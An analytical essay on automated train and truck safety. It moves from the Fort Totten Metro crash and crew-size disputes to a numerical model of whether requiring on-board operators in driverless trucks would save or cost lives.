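On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and ambulances took 52 people to hospital. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how the control system stopped detecting the stationary train.

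Each section of Metro's track has an electrical circuit that detects whether a train is there. The control system uses this information to send every train a speed command, which is zero if the train has to stop. At Fort Totten, a faulty circuit produced a stray signal that looked like the normal signal from an empty section. When a train entered that section, the system stopped detecting it and stopped sending it speed commands, so the train came to a halt.

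The train behind had also received a command to stop. A passenger recalled its operator announcing that another train was ahead and that they would move shortly. The speed command stayed at zero for 39 seconds, then returned to 55 mph, and the train accelerated towards the one ahead, which was no longer being detected. The collision cut the power supply 48 seconds later. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed, so the operator apparently tried to stop the train, but too late.

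She knew a train had been ahead of her, but the new command looked the same as it would have if that train had moved on, and no alarm warned her that it hadn't. People supervising automation are worst at catching silent errors like this one.

Metro switched to manual driving after the crash and did not resume regular automatic operation for 15 years. Manual driving gave operators more reason to watch the track, but it did not remove the danger, because operators still relied on the same circuits and speed commands. The operator of the stationary train in the crash had been driving manually.

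Better maintenance would have been a more reliable safeguard. After two near-collisions in 2005, Metro had developed a test that could reveal this type of fault, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. The NTSB concluded that if crews had used the test after recent work on the circuit, they would have found the problem in time.

### What happened when automatic driving returned

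Washington's Metro restored automatic driving on its Red Line in December 2024 and on the rest of the system by 15 June 2025, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025). An operator still rides in every cab.

The main safety argument for Metro's switch to automatic driving was that it would stop trains from passing red signals. *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), from WMATA, the agency that runs Metro, reported no such overruns on the Red Line in nearly four months of automatic driving, compared with three on the manually driven lines. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because automatic Red Line trains made only about a sixth of the system's station stops. Even if automation had made no difference, there would have been a better than even chance that all three overruns happened elsewhere.

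Later figures are less encouraging. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026), from Metro's safety regulator, lists 14 red-signal overruns in 2024, 11 in 2025 and 9 in the first five months of 2026. The numbers are so small that chance could explain the recent rise, and they don't separate automatic from manual driving. In June 2025, Metro said that no automatic train had passed a red signal since the change. If that is still true, every overrun since the change has involved a manually driven train, even though manual driving is now much less common.

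The overrun at Brentwood in September 2025 shows how this can happen. An operator was taking an empty train to the yard by an unusual route, because a circuit fault had closed the normal entrance. The train lost its speed commands, and a controller allowed the operator to continue manually to within 10 feet of a red signal. Most Metro signals are on the right, but this one was on the left. The operator had learned its location in training but forgotten it, and the train stopped 603 feet past the signal. Nobody was hurt.

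People still drive in many of the more difficult conditions. Metro does not use automatic mode in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, or when workers are on the line, according to The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours, automatic train operation* (2025). Operators therefore get less routine practice but must still handle unusual situations. This plausibly leads to mistakes, though the overrun figures do not prove it.

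Automatic trains have also been much worse at stopping in the right place. Station overruns, where a train goes past its stopping point, rose from 111 in the first ten months of 2024 to 538 in the same period of 2025, according to WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025). WMATA's early figures work out to about one overrun per 3,200 automatic stops, compared with roughly one per 40,000 manual stops. After an overrun, the train normally continues without opening its doors, so passengers miss their stop.

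WMATA says that 99.97% of automatic stops were accurate and that the fault did not involve the equipment that keeps trains apart. Many of the overruns happened at a single station, where one type of railcar misread equipment on the track. Overruns also decreased with experience. The Green and Yellow lines had 25 in their first ten days of automatic driving, compared with 40 on the Red Line (WTOP, *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow lines*, 2025).

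The regulator initially refused to let Metro extend automatic driving to the Green Line. It later approved the last three lines on six conditions, including a detailed analysis of station overruns covering at least 180 days of automatic operation across the whole system. In November 2025, an inspector from the regulator rode a train with new software meant to reduce overruns. At one station, the train had an error and stayed stopped until the operator pressed a restart button. It later stopped short of its mark.

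### Two people on a freight train

American freight railroads are arguing about whether a train needs a second crew member besides the driver. In April 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* set a general minimum of two crew members. The engineer drives, while the conductor looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Smaller railroads can use one-person crews in some cases after notifying the agency. The largest railroads need the agency's approval and must show that one person would be at least as safe as two.

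The agency had dropped a similar proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to override state laws that required larger crews. A federal appeals court overturned the 2019 decision in 2021, partly because the agency had not addressed the safety concerns people had raised.

Railroads challenged the 2024 rule in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), and the Eleventh Circuit ruled against them two to one. The agency's evidence included the growing length of trains, doubts about newly installed automatic braking technology, and research on teamwork and mental workload. About 13,500 people and organisations had commented on the proposal, more than 98.5% of them in favour. One former engineer described how his horn and bell failed to alert a child on the track, and how the conductor ran onto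 the front of the locomotive to warn the child, who survived.

The agency also pointed out that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. This is poor evidence for a second crew member, because most American trains, including all mainline trains on the largest railroads, already had at least two people on board. Much of the rise presumably happened on those trains, and the accident rate does not show that it would have been worse with one person.

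The two accidents that prompted the original proposal are also ambiguous evidence about crew size. In 2013, a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the crew size had contributed. Later that year, an oil train hit a derailed grain train in Casselton, North Dakota. Crew members helped limit the fire, which supports having more people available after an accident but doesn't show that they prevent one.

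The railroads mainly relied on the lack of data showing that one-person crews were more dangerous. The majority replied that the railroads had not shown crew size to be irrelevant to safety either, and that an agency may take precautions before accidents happen. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, objecting that the agency had reached the opposite conclusion in 2019 from largely the same evidence. She also criticised its ten-year cost estimate of $6.6 million for the rule, which left out the extra crew's wages.

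The court decided only that the agency had acted reasonably, which is much easier to show than that two-person crews are safer. The engineers' union BLET praised the Trump administration for defending the Biden-era rule. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person trains have run safely and that no substantial data supports requiring two people.

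### New York's second crew member

New York's dispute was about subway conductors. A 2025 bill would have required the city's transit authority to have a conductor on every train with more than two cars, according to Reinvent Albany's *Group Statement on OPTO Legislation* (2025; OPTO means one-person train operation). The legislature passed the bill with only two votes against, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it.

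Opponents of requiring two operators had data from New York University researchers on their side. Of more than 400 transit lines around the world, only 6% had two operators, and the rest had one or none, according to the Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*. This shows that running a train with one person is normal, but not that it is as safe in New York, where most trains have ten cars and some stations are very old.

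The union's case relied more on experience. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, said in amNewYork's *Hochul vetos two person crews on NYC subways* that cutting staff would make the system less safe "for a whole lot of reasons". He also said the union wanted to stop managers cutting conductors' jobs in the next contract talks. Both motives can be genuine, but neither is a measurement of how crew size affects safety.

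New York could provide better evidence on safety than a count of what other cities do by comparing door injuries, falls and evacuation times on similar trains with one and two crew members. It has run some trains with one person since 2005, including on parts of the A, G, M and 5 services, according to Streetsblog's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*. The comparison would need to account for train length and crowding, since one-person trains may run where the job is easier. For now, the veto leaves crew sizes to the union's contract, which prevents the authority from expanding one-person operation on its own.

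### What carries over to trucks and buses

The success of GoA4 metros is not good evidence that a driverless truck will be safe on an open highway. It is more relevant to a fenced busway or a separate truck lane, where designers can keep other traffic out and control the distance between vehicles. Even there, someone would have to reach passengers or cargo after a breakdown.

The Fort Totten crash is closer to automated driving on a road with an on-board operator, because the automation made an error without raising an alarm and the person in the cab did not correct it in time. The comparison is not exact, since trucks don't depend on a track circuit to detect the vehicle ahead and a truck operator can often see a long way down a straight highway. But a truck's sensors also need maintenance, and relying on an operator to compensate for a fault is a poor substitute for finding it before departure.

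Washington's red-signal overruns suggest a problem for trucks that drive themselves only on highways in good weather. If human drivers take over for snow, diversions and crowded freight yards, they will do the harder driving with less everyday practice. A carrier could have a good record on the highway and still have more crashes at either end of the trip, so its safety figures would need to cover the whole trip.

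The dispute over train crew size applies mainly to attendants, because a conductor can set hand brakes or help firefighters without controlling the train.

Federal regulators also demand different evidence of safety on rails and roads. A large railroad that wants to remove the second crew member from a train has to show that the change would be at least as safe as keeping two, even though the engineer would still be driving. A company that wants to run a Level 4 truck with nobody aboard faces no equivalent federal test, although the truck shares the road with other traffic. The safety case requirement in the BUILD America 250 Act would have reduced this difference.

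## Would a requirement save lives or cost them?

An on-board requirement would save lives if automated trucks crashed more often than human drivers, and would probably lead to more deaths if they crashed much less often. In between, the effect depends on how many crashes operators prevent and how many trucks carriers would still automate if each one needed a paid operator. A simple model shows how these quantities interact. Nobody has measured most of them for trucks, so the model is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting the effect of a particular bill.

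### A model of the net effect

Consider all the miles that trucks would drive with nobody aboard if the law allowed it. Under a requirement, carriers would drive some of those miles with automated trucks that carry an operator, and the rest with conventional trucks. The model uses five quantities:

- ***r***: crashes per mile of a driverless truck
- ***h***: crashes per mile of a conventional truck with a human driver
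- ***c***: the share of the driverless truck's crashes that an on-board operator would prevent
- ***i***: crashes per mile that the operator causes, for example by swerving when the software was right
- ***s***: the share of the miles that carriers still automate under the requirement

On the miles that stay automated, the operator prevents *cr* crashes per mile and causes *i*. On the others, a human driver replaces the software, which changes the crash rate by *h* − *r*. The requirement reduces crashes only if

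*s*(*cr* − *i*) > (1 − *s*)(*h* − *r*)

The following examples use illustrative numbers. Let *h* = 1, so that the other crash rates are multiples of the human one, and let *c* = 0.4, *i* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.3.

If driverless trucks crash half as often as human drivers (*r* = 0.5), the left side is 0.045 and the right side is 0.35, so the requirement causes more deaths than it prevents. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 1,000 crashes, driverless trucks would have 500, and the requirement would raise that to 805. Supervised trucks would have the lowest crash rate, 0.35, but there would be too few of them to offset the added crashes by human drivers.

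If driverless trucks crash 20% more often than human drivers (*r* = 1.2), the two sides are 0.129 and −0.14, and the requirement saves lives by reducing crashes from 1,200 to 931. Slightly more than half of that reduction comes from carriers going back to conventional trucks, and the rest comes from operators correcting the software.

With these inputs, the requirement reduces crashes if *r* is above 0.87. The table shows how this break-even point moves when one input changes.

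| Change from the example | Requirement reduces crashes if *r* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| Operators prevent 10% of crashes (*c* = 0.1) | 0.98 |
| Operators prevent 80% of crashes (*c* = 0.8) | 0.76 |
| Operators cause no crashes (*i* = 0) | 0.85 |
| Operators cause four times as many (*i* = 0.2) | 0.93 |
| Carriers automate nothing (*s* = 0) | 1.00 |
| Carriers still automate 70% of the miles (*s* = 0.7) | 0.58 |
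| Carriers still automate 90% of the miles (*s* = 0.9) | 0.32 |
| Human drivers crash 30% less often (*h* = 0.7) | 0.62 |

The share of miles that carriers automate under a requirement can matter more than the operators' skill. If driverless trucks are twice as safe as human drivers and carriers automate only 30% of the miles, the requirement would not save lives overall, even if operators prevented every crash in the automated trucks. With the original operators, carriers would have to automate at least 77% of the miles for the requirement to save lives.

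A low *r* is likely to come with a low *c*, because operators get less practice and have less reason to stay alert.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

The human crash rate, *h*, has the most data, but national averages include drunk and distracted drivers (Goodall, *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, 2021) and combine all kinds of road. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the turnpike. Comparing driverless trucks on an interstate with human drivers on all roads would make the software look safer than it is.

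The human rate also changes over time. Fatal crash rates for heavy trucks were 13.9% lower in 2024 than in 2019, according to *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organisation. A fair *h* would come from new conventional trucks with automatic emergency braking, since Koopman and Widen warn that this feature alone could explain an automated vehicle's good record.

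For *r*, the good evidence concerns Waymo's cars on city streets, and driverless trucks have driven too few miles to give a useful figure.

The only measured basis for *c* seems to be a study by Waymo's own staff, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, the researchers simulated what the software would have done without the takeover. In 27 of these simulations, the car came into contact with another vehicle or a person. Another 19 contacts actually happened. By this count, operators prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%.

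If *c* were 0.59 for trucks, the break-even point in the example would fall only from 0.87 to 0.82. But truck operators may do worse, because the cars drove on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less, where operators have more time to react and cars need less distance to stop. Most of the contacts were minor, and the count depends on Waymo's model of how other drivers would have responded. On the other hand, many of the contacts that operators failed to prevent involved another driver rear-ending the Waymo car, which a person at the wheel could not easily have avoided.

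The study gives much less information about *i*. In simulation, the software would not have hit anything in more than 99.9% of takeovers. Most of those takeovers had nothing to do with safety, but each gave the operator a chance to make a mistake. Two of the real contacts happened after an operator had taken over, and the simulation suggested that both would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. This is too little evidence to estimate how often operators cause crashes, particularly in a loaded truck.

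### What an operator costs

Nobody has measured *s* either, and both sides have an interest in what people believe about it. AVIA's claim that Colorado's bill would "effectively prohibit" automated trucking implies that *s* is close to zero. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, AB 2286's author argued that a requirement "allows the technology to continue to develop", which implies that *s* is well above zero. Cost estimates mostly support AVIA's claim.

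Running a truck in the United States cost an average of $2.336 per mile in 2025, and general truckload carriers had operating margins below 1%, according to ATRI (2026). Driver wages and benefits were $1.028 per mile, or 44% of the total cost, according to FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports*. That is about $88,000 a year for a truck that covers the average 85,991 miles. A carrier that kept one person aboard would still pay this, plus the cost of the automation. A second operator on similar pay would bring the total to about $3.36 per mile before any automation.

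Preventing crashes would save a carrier far less than an operator's pay, even counting the losses its insurance doesn't cover. Insurance premiums average $0.106 per mile, so halving them would save about $4,600 per truck each year.

Albin Engholm, a Swedish researcher, and two colleagues estimated that mature driverless trucks would cut freight costs by about 15% under pessimistic assumptions, 30% to 40% under intermediate ones and up to 50% under optimistic ones (ITRL, *What will it cost to own & operate driverless trucks*). If those percentages applied to American carriers, who spend 44% of their costs on the driver, keeping an operator would eliminate the saving in all but the optimistic case. *Transition Towards Autonomy*, a master's thesis on the European freight company DFDS, likewise found no significant cost advantage if labour costs stayed the same. It did not find a large loss either,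 so some carriers might still automate to gain experience.

A forecast in SupplyChainBrain's *Autonomous Trucks Could Be Cheaper Than Human Drivers by 2028* puts a driverless truck at $2.03 per mile by 2035 and a conventional one at $2.84. Adding an operator at today's cost would raise the driverless figure to about $3.06, 22 cents more than the conventional truck. Cheaper equipment, or an operator who replaced some remote staff and roadside crews, might close that gap.

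Limits on the operator's working hours would also keep carriers from using the extra hours that a driverless truck can run. Kodiak says its system could run a truck continuously, stopping only for fuel, maintenance and loading.

Cheap driverless freight could also increase the distance trucks drive, which the model assumes is the same with or without a requirement. *Impacts of large-scale driverless truck adoption on the freight transport system* (Engholm, Kristoffersson and Pernestal, 2021) uses Sweden's national freight model to estimate that trucks would drive 15% further if driverless ones ran between hubs on major roads, and 35% further if they could use every road. Much of the extra freight would come from rail and sea.

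Extra driving can reverse the result. If *r* is 0.8 and the other inputs are unchanged, the requirement would raise crashes from 800 to 859 over a fixed distance. But if driverless trucks drove 15% further, they would have 920 crashes, so the requirement would reduce the total. A full comparison would also count the accidents avoided on railways and the value of the extra freight.

### RAND's case against waiting

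The model also describes a single moment, while software changes over time. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND, compares a policy that lets automated vehicles onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with one that waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Even in the short term, the early policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

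RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) includes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, vehicles that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators allow only nearly perfect vehicles, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070, even though drivers adopt them faster.

The early vehicles save more lives mainly because they go on sale 20 years sooner, since they become nearly perfect only about five years before the delayed ones arrive. Kalra and Groves also expect vehicles to improve faster when they drive more, which is plausible, but the rate of improvement is an input to the calculation. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that their model only works out what follows from the user's assumptions and does not predict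 how fast vehicles will improve or spread. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband ran Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and says neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

RAND studied consumer vehicles and did not model an on-board requirement, but its argument is relevant here because the effect of a requirement changes as software improves. At RAND's early threshold of *r* = 0.9, the requirement in the example would prevent 23 crashes for every 1,000 that human drivers would have. Once *r* fell to 0.5, it would add 305 crashes for every 1,000. If trucks drove the same distance every year, one year of the requirement at the later stage would cancel 13 years of benefit at the earlier stage.

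A requirement would slow learning less than a ban would, because supervised trucks also collect data and developers can keep running driverless trucks in other states.

### Objections to early deployment

Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and cause the greatest loss of life in the long run. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Public trust is low enough to make a backlash a real concern. In a survey cited in the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026), 13% of American drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, and 61% said they would be afraid to ride in one.

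An operator on board might prevent a crash that would start a backlash, but the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had an operator. If the public expected operators to prevent such crashes, one that happened with an operator aboard might damage trust just as much.

Koopman and Widen object that early deployment may expose today's road users to extra risk so that future road users can benefit. The objection applies most clearly if the vehicles are less safe than human drivers. If the vehicles are already safer, delay also puts people at risk without their consent, because human drivers will hit some people whom the software would have avoided.

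Their objection is stronger when total harm falls but one group's risk rises. Suppose driverless trucks have half as many crashes as human drivers overall but hit road workers twice as often. With the same *c*, *i* and *s* as before, the requirement would nearly halve crashes involving road workers but raise total crashes by 61%. The European Commission's ethics advisers, whom Koopman and Widen cite, recommend that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. A narrower remedy, such as keeping driverless trucks away from active work zones until the software improves, might work better here.

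Koopman and Widen also warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before engineers withdrew it. Operators would help if the fault gave them time to respond, so having them could still be beneficial even if *r* was low in earlier months.

### Dangerous loads and the operator's own life

In the model so far, all crashes are equally harmful. A crash with a petrol tanker may do ten times as much harm as one with a truck full of furniture, but this multiplies both sides of the inequality by ten, so the larger side stays larger. If driverless tankers crashed half as often as conventional ones, a requirement would cause more deaths with tankers than with ordinary trucks. A dangerous load is therefore a good reason to find out whether the software is safer, but it does not favour a requirement by itself.

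A requirement could still suit dangerous loads better if the person on board reduced the harm after a crash, for example by warning neighbours or guiding firefighters. In the example with *r* = 0.5, the requirement raises crashes from 500 to 805, so the person would need to prevent about 38% of the harm in each crash to offset the increase. That seems high for a tanker that catches fire on impact, especially since the crash may injure the operator, but it is more plausible for a slow leak.

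A crash can also kill the operator. If a driverless truck leaves the road and hits a tree, no one may be hurt, but the same crash with an operator aboard can be fatal. Suppose that, whenever someone is in the cab, truck crashes kill one occupant for every five other people. Counting deaths instead of crashes then raises the break-even crash rate for driverless trucks, relative to human drivers, from 0.87 to 1.09. A requirement would therefore increase deaths even if driverless trucks crashed slightly more often than human drivers, because it would put people back in the cabs.

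Whether to count an operator's death the same as another road user's is partly an ethical question. A legislature might reasonably give more weight to a family in the next lane, who did not agree to the risk, than to an operator who accepted the job and is paid for it. But an operator who needs the work may not have much choice about the risk.

### Permanent, expiring or lifted on evidence

A legislature has to choose without knowing *r*. If it thought *r* was either 0.5 or 1.2, the requirement in the example would reduce expected crashes only if the worse value had more than about a 53% chance of being right. How long the requirement lasts matters because the legislature may learn more later.

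The table compares three rules over ten years. Human drivers would have 1,000 crashes each year over the same distance. The last rule ends two years after *r* falls below the break-even point, to allow time to collect evidence. The figures are calculated from the illustrative inputs, assuming that the requirement does not slow the software's improvement.

| Driverless crash rate | Permanent rule | Expires after five years | Lifted on evidence |
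|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 throughout | 2,690 fewer crashes | 1,345 fewer | 2,690 fewer |
| 1.2 for two years, 0.9 for two, then 0.5 | 1,246 more | 279 fewer | 26 more |
| 0.5 throughout | 3,050 more | 1,525 more | 610 more |

A permanent rule does well only if the software never becomes much safer. An expiry date limits the damage from a mistaken requirement, but lawmakers have to guess the date. Kentucky chose about two years and Colorado's bill about five, with no stated link to how fast trucks improve. The evidence-based rule avoids the worst result in both the first and last rows, but in the middle row the two-year delay cancels its benefit.

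California's legislators have tried to write such a rule. Manufacturers would have sent the state's Department of Motor Vehicles yearly reports of each time the automated system was switched off, and the legislature would have had to approve ending the requirement, according to The Trucker. Under AB 2286, the department would also have recommended whether to remove, modify or keep the requirement, according to Transport Topics' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*. Another bill, AB 33, made the department's report due in January 2031 or five years after testing began, according to a California Assembly analysis. That report would also cover employment, so lawmakers could keep the requirement to protect jobs even if the trucks proved safe.

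Counting how often the system switches off would be a poor test. In Waymo's 2019 data, fewer than one takeover in 1,000 prevented a contact, so a company could halve its count by telling operators to be less cautious, without making the software safer. Simulating each takeover, as Schwall and colleagues did, is more informative, but someone outside the company would need to check the simulation.

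The requirement could also delay the evidence needed to lift it. If few carriers automate under it, supervised miles accumulate slowly, and driverless miles have to come from other states. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), a RAND press release, reports that RAND's earlier research found that proving safety by road testing before deployment would take "decades or longer". Waymo's fleet has since driven 271 million driverless miles, but it did so carrying passengers in places that allowed driverless cars. A state could get similar data on trucks by exempting a limited number of driverless trucks from its requirement, provided their owners reported every mile and crash.

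The threshold for lifting the requirement also affects how developers behave. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that if the law requires only that vehicles be safer than the average driver, companies may make them just safe enough to comply. A state could respond by lifting the requirement in steps, starting with clear weather and rural interstates, and requiring a lower crash rate at each step.
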